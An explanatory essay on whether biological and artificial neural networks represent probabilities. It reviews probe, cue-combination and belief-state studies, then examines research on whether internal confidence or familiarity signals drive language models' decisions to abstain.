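The retina's signals contain enough information to identify an object, but as Lippl and colleagues note, a simple weighted sum of neurons' activity can extract that information only in a later area, the inferotemporal cortex. Similarly, a test that decodes a posterior from a signal may show only that the signal contains the information needed to compute it.

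In *Efficient probabilistic inference in generic neural networks trained with non-probabilistic feedback*, Orhan and Ma (2017) trained small networks on nine tasks from perception research. The inputs were simulated neurons with random spike counts. A gain setting controlled how strongly these neurons responded, and higher gain made the input more reliable, as in the example with two neurons. The only feedback the networks received during training was the correct answers, never probabilities.

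In the *cue combination* task, a network had to estimate a hidden quantity from two input populations that both responded to it, much as a person might locate an object by sight and sound. The best estimate gives more weight to the more reliable population. One network was trained on only 50 examples, all with equal gains for the two populations. When Orhan and Ma then made one population's gain up to five times the other's, the network shifted weight toward the more reliable population, and its typical error was only 11% above the lowest possible error.

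This training rewards a network for finding the mean of the posterior but not for tracking its width. To test whether the network tracked the width anyway, Orhan and Ma froze the hidden layer of a network trained on two cues. They then built it into a larger network that also received a third cue, and trained only the other parts.

The width matters when the third cue arrives. Suppose the first two cues together give an estimate of 10, and the third cue gives 16 with a variance of 4. If the estimate of 10 has a variance of 1, it should get 80% of the weight, and the combined estimate is 11.2. If its variance is also 4, the combined estimate is 13. If the frozen layer passed on only the number 10, the larger network could not tell these cases apart. But the larger network's estimates were nearly optimal, so Orhan and Ma concluded that the frozen layer implicitly represented uncertainty. A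 layer trained on *coordinate transformation*, which involves adding two hidden quantities, also worked well as the frozen part.

Kalburge and Lengyel show that a "copycat" layer, which only copies its inputs, passes the same test. The larger network does just as well with this layer because the spike counts contain all the information it needs, and its other layers can learn the missing calculation. Passing the test therefore shows that the frozen layer preserves information about uncertainty, but not that it calculates the uncertainty itself.

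Orhan and Ma themselves noted that such information is probably easy to preserve. Even a small number of random projections, which are randomly weighted sums of the inputs, can keep much of it. But networks with random, untrained hidden layers performed much worse than fully trained networks of the same size. Training therefore made the information more useful, even if it did not produce a posterior.

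### Sufficiency and minimality

Kalburge and Lengyel rule out a layer that merely copies its inputs by checking what information the layer has discarded as well as what it has kept. In the example with two neurons, counts of 6 and 4 give odds of 4 to 1, as do 7 and 5 or 12 and 10, because only the difference between the counts matters. A state that stores this difference, 2, keeps everything needed for the posterior and nothing else. Storing both counts keeps unnecessary information, while storing only which neuron fired more loses necessary information, because it treats 6 and 4 the same as 12 and 8, which give odds of 16 to 1.

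A state is *sufficient* if it carries as much information about the posterior as the inputs do. It is *minimal* if, among the sufficient states, it carries as little information as possible about the inputs. In symbols, let X be the inputs, z the hidden quantity and r the state, and let I measure information. The ideal state is the r that minimises

I(X; r), subject to I(z; X | r) ≤ α.

Under this condition, the inputs add almost nothing about z for someone who already knows r. The small number α limits how much they can add.

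Minimality also rules out states that track a cause of uncertainty rather than uncertainty itself. A test of source invariance covers only the sources that researchers think to vary, such as contrast and darkness, but a minimal state cannot contain extra information about any source.

Information in this sense is hard to estimate in a neural network, so Kalburge and Lengyel use probes instead, in a method they call the *functional information bottleneck*. They train a *posterior probe* with 512 hidden units to recover the correct posterior from the layer being tested, and an *input probe* to reconstruct the original inputs from the same layer. If the layer represents only the posterior, the posterior probe should succeed and the input probe should do badly.

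The researchers compare each trained network with two benchmarks. One is the copycat, where both probes should succeed on the layer. The other is a layer they built by hand as a probabilistic population code, so its activity encodes the posterior and little else.

They distinguish between *strong* and *weak* probabilistic representations. A strong one contains the posterior and has irreversibly discarded the rest of the input. A weak one may keep other information, as long as a simple weighted sum of its activity gives the posterior, so later processes can ignore the rest. To test for the weak form, the researchers trained a third probe, a linear one with no hidden layer, which could do little calculation of its own.

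### What trained networks keep

Kalburge and Lengyel repeated the cue combination and coordinate transformation tasks. The networks had two input populations of 50 neurons each, a hidden layer of 200 units and one output. Each population's gain took one of five values from 0.25 to 1.25. Some networks trained on all five values, some on only the lowest and highest, and some on only the lowest two.

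In the third task, *Kalman filtering*, the network tracked a quantity that changed over 40 steps. At each step the quantity became 0.75 times its previous value plus some random change, and the network received a noisy measurement of it. The best method, a Kalman filter, averages each new measurement with a prediction based on earlier ones, and gives the new measurement less weight when measurements are noisier. The noise level varied from trial to trial, and the network had to estimate it from the measurements. If the network had been given the noise level, the width of the posterior would not have depended on the measurements.

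This task needs memory, so the researchers used recurrent networks, which feed their hidden activity back in at the next step. They chose 13 hidden units because a filter that uses only the last 13 measurements is almost exactly as good as one that uses them all. The copycat for this task stored the last 13 measurements. The researchers used separate input probes to try to recover the newest measurement and those from 1, 2, 4 and 7 steps earlier.

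The networks performed all three tasks close to optimally, and only slightly worse at noise levels outside their training range. But the probes detected no strong probabilistic representation in any of the networks.

| Task | Could the posterior probe recover the posterior? | Had the network discarded its inputs? | Could the linear probe recover the posterior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue combination | Yes, but often only its mean after training on the two lowest gains | No more than the copycat | Yes, but it could from the copycat too |
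| Coordinate transformation | Fairly well | No more than the copycat | Better than from the copycat, worse than from the population code |
| Kalman filtering | Worse than from either benchmark | Partly, especially older measurements | Little sign of it |

In cue combination, the networks trained on the two lowest gains first developed a layer from which the posterior probe could recover the posterior well, but they lost part of this information with more training. By the end, they resembled a system that represents the mean of the posterior but uses the same width on every trial. Such a system can give good answers without tracking how uncertain each one is.

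The linear probe results show why the weak form can be too easy to satisfy. In cue combination, the logarithm of the posterior is already a weighted sum of the input spikes, so the copycat has a weak probabilistic representation just by copying its inputs. Coordinate transformation is a better test, because the best estimate requires multiplying the activity of one population by that of the other. In that task, the posterior was easier to read from the trained layer than from the copycat's. But training did not significantly reduce the difference between the linear and nonlinear probes, so it had not clearly made the posterior easier to read.

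The researchers also tried to force the networks to compress their inputs by shrinking the hidden layer. In cue combination, they reduced it step by step from 200 units to 6, and performance fell considerably. Four numbers are enough to describe the posterior, so a network that had found this compact description should have performed about as well with 6 units. In Kalman filtering, they reduced the layer from 13 units to 5, too few to store the measurements needed for an accurate posterior. The networks still performed well, but they encoded uncertainty no better than the copycat.

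A network can do nearly as well as possible on the Kalman task while hardly keeping track of how noisy the measurements are. The best long-run weight on a new measurement is about 0.7 at the lowest noise level and 0.4 at the highest, but a filter that always used 0.5 would have a typical error only about 11% above the best possible at the lowest level and 3% above it at the highest.

The training did little to reward the networks for keeping a posterior. In coordinate transformation, as Orhan and Ma point out, the best way to combine the two inputs does not depend on how reliable they are. In cue combination, a network has to compare the reliability of its two inputs, but it is not rewarded for representing how uncertain its final answer is. The results are strong evidence that near-optimal answers do not require a compact representation of the posterior. They are less informative about networks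 that have to use their uncertainty, for example to decide when to decline a question or look for more evidence. Kalburge and Lengyel leave open what would produce such a representation, and suggest varying the size and depth of networks, the feedback they train on and the noise inside them.

### Whether minimality is too strict

A flexible system may benefit from keeping more than the posterior. Suppose controller B has calculated r = 0.3 from hard vibration, and then learns that 50% of sound parts vibrate hard in hot weather, not 14%. In that weather, the probability of a fault is only about 0.11. B can make this correction if it has kept a record of the vibration. If it has kept only the 0.3, it cannot determine whether the number came from vibration, which it should now discount, or from the part's age, which should count as much as before.

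The right response to uncertainty can also depend on its cause. A driver who can't judge the distance of a car should clean the windscreen if it is dirty, but slow down if there is fog. A perfectly source-invariant signal would not be enough to choose between these actions. Lippl and colleagues accept that one population of neurons could plausibly encode both uncertainty and its sources, so they treat source invariance as a matter of degree.

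Kalburge and Lengyel include the weak form because destroying information may be a bad idea when a system does not know which tasks it will face. They apply the requirement only to particular circuits and do not expect a whole brain to be minimal, since the light-sensitive cells in the eye have to preserve the input.

Even within one circuit, the result depends on the strength of the probe. If only a very large network can reconstruct the inputs from a layer, the simpler circuits that read this layer may be unable to use them. In *Learning optimal representations with the decodable information bottleneck*, Vedantam, Schwab and colleagues define both what a representation keeps and what it discards relative to a chosen family of decoders. By this standard, leftover information that no later process can read would not count against a layer. To apply the standard to a brain, researchers would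 first have to find out what the later processes can read.

Minimality is not enough for credence-like use either, nor is it necessary. If controller A discarded the vibration record and kept only r, it would have a strong probabilistic representation but would still use r only to trip the stop. A version of B that kept the full record alongside r would fail the strong test, even though it uses r as a probability in several decisions.

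It therefore seems better to ask what later processes respond to than what a layer contains. Walker and colleagues suggest doing this by applying their criteria for representations, such as sensitivity and invariance, to a state's effect on behaviour. In the example with two neurons, changing the stored counts from 6 and 4 to 7 and 5 leaves the posterior the same, so decisions that depend only on the probability of each tilt should not change. Changing the counts to 12 and 8 raises the probability of 0 degrees from 0.8 to 0.94, and the decisions should change by as much as that increase justifies.

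The larger network with the copycat layer might pass this test, because its other layers have learned to combine the cues correctly. In that case the network does calculate with uncertainty, but it does so in layers after the copycat layer, so researchers should probe those instead.

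## Combining the signal with other information

When a second gauge gives a reading, controller B should revise r by an amount that depends on both the reading and the old value of r. Suppose r is 0.3 and the gauge reads high, which is three times as likely if the part is faulty as if it is sound. The odds of a fault were 0.3 to 0.7, or 3/7. The reading triples them to 9/7, so the probability of a fault rises to 9/16, or about 0.56. If running a faulty machine costs 20, the expected loss from running rises from 6 to about 11, and B now stops the machine.

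The same reading has a smaller effect when r starts near either end of the scale. It raises 0.01 only to 0.03, and 0.9 only to 0.96. A controller that had learned to add 0.26 for every high reading would be right when r is 0.3, but when r is 0.9 it would get 1.16, which is not a probability. Another controller might connect the gauge to its own relay and stop the machine if either r passes 0.5 or the gauge reads high. After a high reading, it would stop a machine with an r of 0.01, even though the expected loss from running it would be only 0.6. Both controllers use r and the gauge, but neither combines them as probabilities.

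The right revision also depends on how the sources are related. Multiplying the odds by three is correct only if the gauge's reading is independent of vibration among parts in the same condition. If the gauge were a second vibration sensor, it would repeat evidence that r already includes, and r should stay at 0.3.

So the old value of r has to affect how much the new evidence matters, and the evidence has to change r. In *How Does the Brain Compute with Probabilities?*, a joint paper by proponents of rival theories, Haefner, Savin and colleagues (2024) include a similar requirement in their definition of representation. In their view, neural activity represents a probability distribution only if some mapping links the two and later computations follow the rules of probability under that mapping.

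### Sight and touch

For a quantity such as height, the system has to combine two estimates. Suppose a bar looks 56 mm tall and feels 52 mm tall, and the typical error (the standard deviation) is 2 mm for sight and 4 mm for touch. If the errors are independent and follow bell curves, and all heights were equally probable beforehand, multiplying the two likelihoods gives another bell curve. Its peak is an average of the estimates x₁ and x₂, weighted by their *precision*, which is one divided by the variance σ²:

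combined estimate = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Here the precisions are 1/4 for sight and 1/16 for touch, so sight gets 80% of the weight, and the combined estimate is 55.2 mm. The precisions add up to 5/16, so the combined variance is 16/5, or 3.2. The typical error is therefore about 1.8 mm, smaller than for either sense alone.

In 2002, Marc Ernst and Martin Banks tested whether people combine sight and touch in this way. Four people examined two bars, each for one second, and judged which was taller. They saw the bars as patterns of dots in depth and felt them between finger and thumb through devices that simulated a solid object. Ernst and Banks made sight less reliable by scattering the dots in depth, at four levels of noise.

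The researchers first measured each sense alone. People using only touch could reliably detect a difference of about 8.5% of the bar's average height of 55 mm. The threshold for sight was 4% without noise and 20% with the most noise. Since the variance is proportional to the square of the threshold, the weight on sight without noise should be 0.085²/(0.085² + 0.04²), or 0.82. With the most noise, it should be 0.15.

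People then used both senses at once, and for one bar in each pair, the height they saw differed from the height they felt by up to 6 mm. The researchers found the weights by identifying the ordinary bar that seemed as tall as the mismatched one. The weights were close to the predictions, and people detected smaller differences with both senses than with either alone, by about the amount predicted. Because people received no feedback and the noise level changed at random between trials, they must have set the weights afresh each time.

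This rules out fixed weights and the idea that sight always dominates touch. But it is weak evidence that people calculate with probabilities, because a rule that doesn't use probabilities gives the same averages. The rule might be to rely less on sight the more the dots scatter, or it might be a version of the programmer's penalties from an earlier section, which is another case of model indeterminacy. Ernst and Banks suggest a mechanism that doesn't calculate variances. In it, different neurons respond most to different heights, and the brain multiplies the visual responses by the responses to touch. Noise spreads the visual responses over more neurons, so the peak of the product moves towards the height that the hand feels.

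The experimenters also did not ask people for the width of the posterior. A person who uses the combined estimate as a credence should be more willing to bet on it than on either estimate alone. People's judgements became more precise, but this could have happened without any signal of that precision.

Larger conflicts between sight and touch would be more informative. If the bar looks 56 mm tall and feels 20 mm tall, the hand is probably on a different object. An estimate based on a generative model that includes this possibility would ignore touch, whereas the weights above would give 48.8 mm. Ernst and Banks note that the nervous system may discount a source that disagrees strongly with another, but the conflicts in their experiment never exceeded 11% of the bar's height.

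### Adding spikes to multiply likelihoods

In the moving-dots task, new evidence keeps arriving from the same source. *Probabilistic population codes for Bayesian decision making* (Beck, Ma and colleagues, 2008) proposed that neurons can combine this evidence by addition.

In the previous section's example, each spike from one neuron doubles the odds in favour of a tilt of 0 degrees, and each spike from the other halves them. If the neurons fire 6 and 4 spikes at first, the odds are 4 to 1. If they then fire 5 and 4, these new spikes alone give odds of 2 to 1. Together, the two moments should give odds of 8 to 1. A later pair of neurons can get this result just by adding up the spikes from each neuron. The totals are 11 and 8, and a difference of three spikes means odds of 2³, or 8 to 1. Replacing the two tilts with two directions of motion gives the monkey's task.

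Addition works here because of how the noise behaves. Suppose the neurons are independent and each one's spike count follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the average. The probability of n spikes from a neuron with an average of f is then proportional to fⁿe⁻ᶠ. The two averages are 8 and 4 for one tilt and 4 and 8 for the other. They add up to 12 either way, so the factors e⁻ᶠ cancel when we compare the tilts. If the neurons fire n₁ and n₂ spikes, the ratio of the two probabilities is (8/4)ⁿ¹ × (4/8)ⁿ². Raising the contrast multiplies all the averages by the same number, which also cancels. A later process can therefore add spikes from clear and unclear moments without tracking which were which. The clear moments count for more because they produce more spikes.

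Plain addition can fail with other kinds of noise. If higher contrast doubled the average responses but left the size of the noise unchanged, each extra spike at high contrast would shift the log odds twice as much as one at low contrast. Plain addition would then give high-contrast moments too little weight, and the later process would need a separate signal of contrast.

Much of Beck and colleagues' work is a model, which shows that networks with Poisson-like noise could accumulate evidence without losing information and then select the most probable action. The model predicts that on every trial, neurons in the monkey's lateral intraparietal area encode a probability distribution that predicts the animal's performance. The recordings they present are consistent with this, but they did not observe one set of neurons adding up the spikes of another. Haefner and colleagues caution that each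 leading theory of how neurons encode probabilities has supporting data, but it is often unclear how well these data exclude the other theories, and few studies compare several theories directly.

A system that just counted spikes as votes would also choose 0 degrees, because 11 is more than 8. The exact difference of three spikes matters only for decisions that depend on the odds, such as whether to take a sure reward.

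### Exact posteriors for artificial networks

Researchers who study artificial networks can generate the data themselves and so calculate the exact posterior at every step. They often use a *hidden Markov process*, which moves at random between hidden states and emits a visible symbol at each step.

B's machine becomes such a process if the part can fail between readings. Suppose a sound part has a 10% chance of going bad each hour, and a faulty part stays faulty. If r is 0.3 now, then in an hour, before any new reading, it should be 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37. As before, 54% of faulty parts and 14% of sound ones vibrate hard. The probability that the part is faulty and the machine vibrates hard is therefore 0.37 × 0.54 = 0.200, and the corresponding probability for a sound part is 0.63 × 0.14 = 0.088. If the machine does vibrate hard, r rises to 0.200 / (0.200 + 0.088) = 0.69. If it runs smoothly,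 r falls to 0.24. The new r is the starting point for the next hour.

For any number of states, let η be the list of their current probabilities. For each symbol x, let T⁽ˣ⁾ be a table that gives, for every pair of states, the probability of moving from the first to the second while emitting x. The new posterior is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the entries, so that the new probabilities sum to 1. The literature calls η a *belief state*, which is a technical name for this posterior.

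In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next symbol of such processes without ever showing them the hidden states. One process, Mess3, has three states, so each posterior is three numbers that add up to 1, and we can plot it as a point in a triangle. The posteriors that occur in Mess3 form a fractal. The researchers recorded the 64 activations at the end of the network for every possible input, then used linear regression to predict the posterior from them, and the predicted points formed the same fractal.

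It emerged gradually during training and also appeared when the researchers fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the posteriors among the inputs, all the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

In Mess3, the probabilities of the next symbol determine the posterior, so the fractal could just reflect the network's prediction of that symbol. A second process separates the posterior from this prediction. It emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether the first two match. Many of its 36 posteriors predict the same next symbol but different later ones. Distances between activations matched distances between posteriors closely (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and matched distances between next-symbol predictions much less well (0.31). However, the researchers found this pattern only when they combined the activations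 of all the layers.

Copied inputs are still a problem for decoding. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained small transformers on processes with four hidden states. A probe recovered the posterior well from the trained networks, but about equally well from untrained networks of the same design. A record of the last four symbols worked at least as well. When the symbols indicated the state moderately clearly, for example, the probe's error was 0.0246 for the trained networks, 0.0247 for the untrained ones and 0.0114 for the four symbols. The network of Shai and colleagues did improve with training, so the result may depend on the process.

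### Changing the posterior inside a network

Shai and colleagues did not test whether their network uses the posterior. Emneby, Yocum and Allen tested this on the same Mess3 network in *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026). They used a probe to find the change in activations that should move the posterior to a chosen target. They then made that change and compared the network's prediction with the one the target posterior implies.

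A probe fitted with ordinary regression, as in Shai and colleagues' work, decoded the posterior almost perfectly, but changing the activations along its directions had virtually no effect on the predictions. A probe with a penalty on large weights had a decoding error about 40 times as large. Yet changing the activations along its directions moved the predictions mostly as a change in the posterior should, and the error in those predictions was about a hundredth of the first probe's.

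The reason is that, when directions vary independently, regression gives each one a weight equal to its covariance with the target divided by its variance. A direction with a covariance of 0.001 and a variance of 0.0001 gets a weight of 10, although it hardly varies and may do nothing in the network. The penalty in effect adds a constant to the variance. If the constant is 0.1, this weight drops to 0.01. The weight on a direction with a covariance of 1 and a variance of 2 drops only from 0.5 to 0.48. In the Mess3 network, one direction with almost no variance accounted for about 92% of the ordinary probe's squared weight.

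Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty strength by checking which probe steered best, so the good steering is partly a result of selection. But they fitted each candidate probe only to decode the posterior, and the one that steered best pointed in roughly the same directions as those found by a method that searches for causal effects and ignores decoding.

In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on two processes that react to each other's symbols. The networks kept the posteriors for the two processes in separate sets of directions. When the researchers replaced one posterior with one from a different history, the prediction moved about 98% of the way from its original value to the value probability theory requires. Partial replacements produced intermediate predictions, whereas a switch would have changed the prediction abruptly at some point.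 The researchers could not steer every process they tried in this way.

Language models seem to form similar posteriors for processes that appear only in a prompt. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 processes, 30 of them designed for the study. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear probes could decode the posterior, with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. The researchers then replaced the posteriors at the last ten positions with posteriors from another sequence. In the final third of the layers, this shifted the next prediction to what the new posteriors implied, with about the same accuracy as the unmodified model's own predictions. Inserting random posteriors did not produce the target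 prediction.

### Updating a posterior or recalculating it

These interventions show how networks turn a posterior into a prediction. To combine that posterior with new evidence, a network must also use it as the prior when the next symbol arrives, and the interventions do not show that this happens.

To test this in a controller, an engineer could raise r from 0.3 to 0.5 just before the second gauge reads high. B would then triple the odds from 1 to 3, making r 0.75. A controller that stored all its readings and recalculated r from scratch each time would get 0.56, the same value as without the engineer's change.

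A transformer could easily work like the second controller, because it has access to all the earlier symbols at every step. In the standard design, later positions read the earlier layers at previous positions but never the final output there. Emneby and colleagues changed the activations at the very end of the network, so the new posterior could not have affected how the network handled the next symbol. Balcells and colleagues could change the posterior without changing the next prediction, and still detect the change in later layers. It is still unknown whether this affects predictions of later symbols.

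In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on a process with three hidden states. The transformer appears to make predictions without updating a posterior step by step. It attended mainly to a few recent symbols, and its output weights nearly matched those of a simple predictor that uses a fixed weighted sum of the last eight symbols. In 12 pretrained language models, no single method explained the predictions across all 75 processes they tried. They also found information in earlier layers that a probe could read but that later layers bypassed.

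Other transformers may do something in between. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) argues that attention, which lets a transformer draw on earlier positions, performs a constrained form of Bayesian updating, making partial updates in parallel instead of one after another.

Recurrent networks are better suited to the engineer's test because they must carry their state from one symbol to the next. In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds of network on processes with two hidden variables. They took pairs of histories that differed only in what they implied about the second variable, swapped the corresponding part of the internal state, and recorded the predictions that followed. Some of this information makes no difference to the next symbol, so it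 can affect predictions only through later updates. After further training that rewarded decisions based only on the first variable, a recurrent network could still encode this information even though its updates no longer used it.

Li and colleagues found that further training a transformer to imitate example answers that ignored the second variable reduced that variable's effect on the network's decisions to 15% of its original size. Information about the variable remained almost as decodable as before, at 98% of the original level for the part that affects the next symbol. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from the original model earned the same reward and left the effect on decisions at full strength. In the network trained on examples, the second variable still affected predictions of the next symbol, so the network kept using the posterior for prediction after it had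 largely stopped using it for decisions.

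## Does internal confidence drive a language model's decision not to answer?

Researchers could calculate the exact posterior that the small networks in the previous section should have, but they can't do this for a language model answering a trivia question. They can still observe whether the model answers or says that it doesn't know, a decision that ought to depend on confidence. A degree of confidence could drive this decision, but so could something much simpler.

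### A default refusal that familiar names switch off

Anthropic researchers found a simple mechanism of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, and described it in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread in 2025. The model guessed pickleball when they gave it the start of a sentence, "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", but it apologised and declined to answer when they asked the same thing as a question in a chat.

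To find out why, they broke the network's activity down into *features*, each of which becomes active on a recognisable kind of text, and traced which features strengthen or weaken others. A group they call "can't answer" features makes the model start an apology. Features that respond to any chat between a person and an assistant activate this group, so the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen the group further. When the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers.

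The researchers then changed the features directly. When they turned up the known-answer features for the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they turned these features down for the question about Jordan, the model sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But turning up the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. Most interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity, which suggests the researchers had found only part of the mechanism.

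The circuit can misfire when a question includes a familiar name but the model lacks the answer. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the known-answer features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. For Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it declined without any intervention.

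The mechanism looks like a switch because the features' only known effect is to hold back a fixed response. This mistake alone doesn't make it a switch, since a degree of confidence can also be wrong.

Preliminary results in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) complicate this account. When told to act as a preschool student, the same model said that it didn't know the square root of 27, although it answered correctly without that instruction. Features for role-playing as a child and a feature for hard problems both strengthened the "I don't know" response. The hard-problem feature was also active when the model played a graduate student, but in that role the model answered. The feature was inactive for the square root of 25, which the model answered when playing a preschooler, and turning the feature up there made a refusal more likely.

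The effect of the difficulty feature therefore depends on the role. However, a relay with two inputs would behave the same way. If difficulty and the preschool role each added 1 to a total, and the model declined whenever the total passed 1.5, it would decline only when both were present.

### Familiarity in degrees

Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, asked whether a model's familiarity with a name is all-or-nothing or a matter of degree. The study used the names of 1,200 real Polish people and cities, sorted by Wikipedia page views, and 240 invented names. Probes read a familiarity score from each of twelve models just before the model answered a question about each name. In the largest of the Bielik models, which are trained specifically for Polish, the score rose with popularity across the whole range (a correlation of 0.57). In Gemma 4 12B and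 Qwen3 14B, the score separated real names from invented ones but hardly varied with popularity (correlations of 0.09 and 0.11).

Of the four models Brzezinka checked for refusals, only Gemma declined any questions. The other three, including the large Bielik model, each gave 1,600 answers without refusing, even about people who don't exist. So the most finely graded signal had no effect on refusals, and Gemma's signal was one of the least graded. Gemma also declined more than half of the questions about real people but only 3% of those about cities, so its refusals depended on more than familiarity.

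Brzezinka then steered Gemma at thirteen strengths on questions about athletes. Pushing its activations towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing them towards "familiar" lowered refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to 0%, and the model made up fluent biographies. Pushing them in random directions by the same amount never produced a refusal and garbled the text instead.

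Refusals changed gradually with the strength of the steering in both directions. A simple switch would produce the same curve, so the gradual change doesn't show that the model uses degrees of confidence. Suppose 42 athletes have familiarity scores spread between 0 and 10, and the model declines whenever the score is below 3. Subtracting 1 from every score moves the athletes who scored between 3 and 4 below the threshold, and subtracting 2 adds those between 4 and 5. The share of refusals rises gradually, even though the model makes each decision by checking a single threshold.

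Brzezinka also points out that the steering continued throughout the answer. The result shows that this direction can control refusals, but not that the familiarity a model computes while reading a question normally controls them.

### Abstention with a fixed instruction

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, published by Dharshan Kumaran and four co-authors in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2026, measures confidence in an answer instead of familiarity with a name. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, and had them answer without first reasoning in writing. These models date from 2024 and 2025 and are considerably weaker than today's best.

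In Phase 1, each model answered 1,000 factual questions with four options and no way to decline. The researchers measured the model's confidence as the probability it assigned to its chosen option. The raw probabilities were much too high, so the researchers divided the scores used to compute them by a constant fitted on other questions. For GPT-4o the constant was 4.1, which would turn a probability of 99% into about 75% if there were only two options.

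In Phase 2, GPT-4o had a fifth option, to abstain, and was instructed to choose it rather than risk an error when no answer was clearly correct. It abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its accuracy was 63.7% when it had to answer every question and 69.1% on the questions it chose to answer. Its confidence in Phase 1 predicted which questions it would decline about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty, the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia or the question's wording did.

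According to the researchers' fitted curve, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. The chance of abstaining fell gradually as confidence rose, from 73% at a confidence of 57% to 27% at a confidence of 97%. The midpoint is uncertain, because the coefficients the researchers list for a curve based on confidence alone put it at about 56%.

Phase 2 meets none of the criteria for credence-like use, because abstaining is a single response to a fixed instruction. As an earlier section explained, a single threshold doesn't determine a scale, and a noisy relay would also have a soft transition. Still, the result makes it likely that abstention depends on something closely related to confidence.

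### Steering Gemma's confidence

Phase 3 tested whether changing the internal signal would change the decision. The researchers chose 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly in Phase 2. Half had a large gap between Gemma's confidence in the best answer and its confidence in abstaining, and half had a small gap. The researchers subtracted one group's average activations from the other's to get a steering vector, then added it to or subtracted it from the model's activations while it worked on 500 new questions.

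Gemma abstained on 66.5% of the questions with the strongest push towards low confidence, about 28% without steering, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% at the low-confidence extreme to 53.7% at the high-confidence extreme, as we would expect if it was attempting questions it would otherwise have declined.

But the vector might directly affect whether the model answers or abstains, without changing how confident it is in any answer. In the high-confidence group, the best answer had an average probability of 0.64 and abstaining (option 5) had 0.12. In the low-confidence group, the figures were 0.29 and 0.27. The gap between the best answer and abstaining was therefore 0.50 larger in the high-confidence group, and 0.15 of that difference came from the lower probability of abstaining. So the vector probably includes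 whatever makes the model lean towards abstaining.

The researchers addressed this with a *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate quantity. Their main mediator, the change in the best answer's probability minus the change in the probability of abstaining, accounted for 67% of the effect of steering. Another 26% passed through a change in policy, meaning how often the model abstains at a given level of confidence in its best answer. They concluded that steering works mainly by moving confidence from abstaining to the answers.

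The trouble is that this mediator is almost the same thing as the decision. Gemma always chose the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than the best answer. Without steering, the best answer had an average probability of 0.37 and abstaining had 0.25, a gap of 0.12. On a question with these values, the model will abstain if the mediator falls below −0.12 and answer if it stays above. This is true whatever the steering does inside the network. Even a vector that only promoted the digit 5 would have to work through this mediator. (The analysis leaves out each question's starting gap, which is one reason why the share is 67% and not 100%.)

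The best answer became more probable whenever abstaining became less probable, but this also doesn't by itself show that the model became more confident in its answer. The five probabilities add up to 1, so one can't fall unless others rise. Suppose steering only weakens the model's tendency to abstain, so that the probability of option 5 falls from 0.25 to 0.10. The four answers now share 0.90 instead of 0.75, and the best one rises from 0.37 to 0.44, even though the answers still have the same probabilities relative to each other.

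The researchers built the vector from correct answers only, so it shouldn't simply separate right answers from wrong ones, and they balanced the four answer positions. They also compared each question with itself before and after steering. When they adjusted for difficulty as well, the mediator still accounted for about 71% of the effect. These controls make it unlikely that difficulty explains the result, but they don't show whether steering changed the model's confidence or directly pushed it towards or away from abstaining.

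The researchers built the vector with the abstention option present because a steering vector should come from the setting in which it will be used. That is a sensible way to get a strong effect, but their Phase 4 results show a problem with it. When GPT-4o could abstain, its confidence in the best answer had a correlation of −0.91 with abstaining, and the researchers concluded that this confidence was an output of the decision rather than an input. The mediator in Phase 3 relies on confidence measured in the same kind of setting.

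A better mediator would be the best answer's share of the total probability on the four real answers. In the example above, this share is 0.49 both before and after steering, which correctly indicates that nothing about the answers has changed. The researchers used such shares to compare Phases 1 and 2. If steering raised the share, and abstention fell most on the questions where the share rose most, it would be much more plausible that steering works through confidence.

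Phase 3 is therefore good evidence that a direction inside Gemma controls abstention, but weaker evidence that this direction represents how confident Gemma is in its answer.

### Giving the model a threshold

Phase 4 tested the models' sensitivity to context. The researchers told the models to judge privately how likely their answer was to be correct, answer if that likelihood was above a given percentage, and otherwise choose option 5 to ask for help. The percentage ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of ten.

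All the models abstained more at higher thresholds, and their Phase 1 confidence still helped to predict their decisions. For GPT-4o, the threshold alone explained 11% of the variation, and adding confidence raised this to 24%. But an instruction to be very careful might also make a model abstain more, without the model comparing its confidence with the threshold. The threshold at which a model starts abstaining is more informative. If a model is 80% confident and uses that confidence as a probability, it should start abstaining when the threshold passes 80%.

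| Model | Abstention in Phase 2 | Implied threshold in Phase 2 | Weight on confidence relative to the instructed threshold | Threshold at which it abstains half the time when 80% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 77% | 1.80 | 46% |
| Qwen 80B | 43.8% | 68% | 1.49 | 67% |
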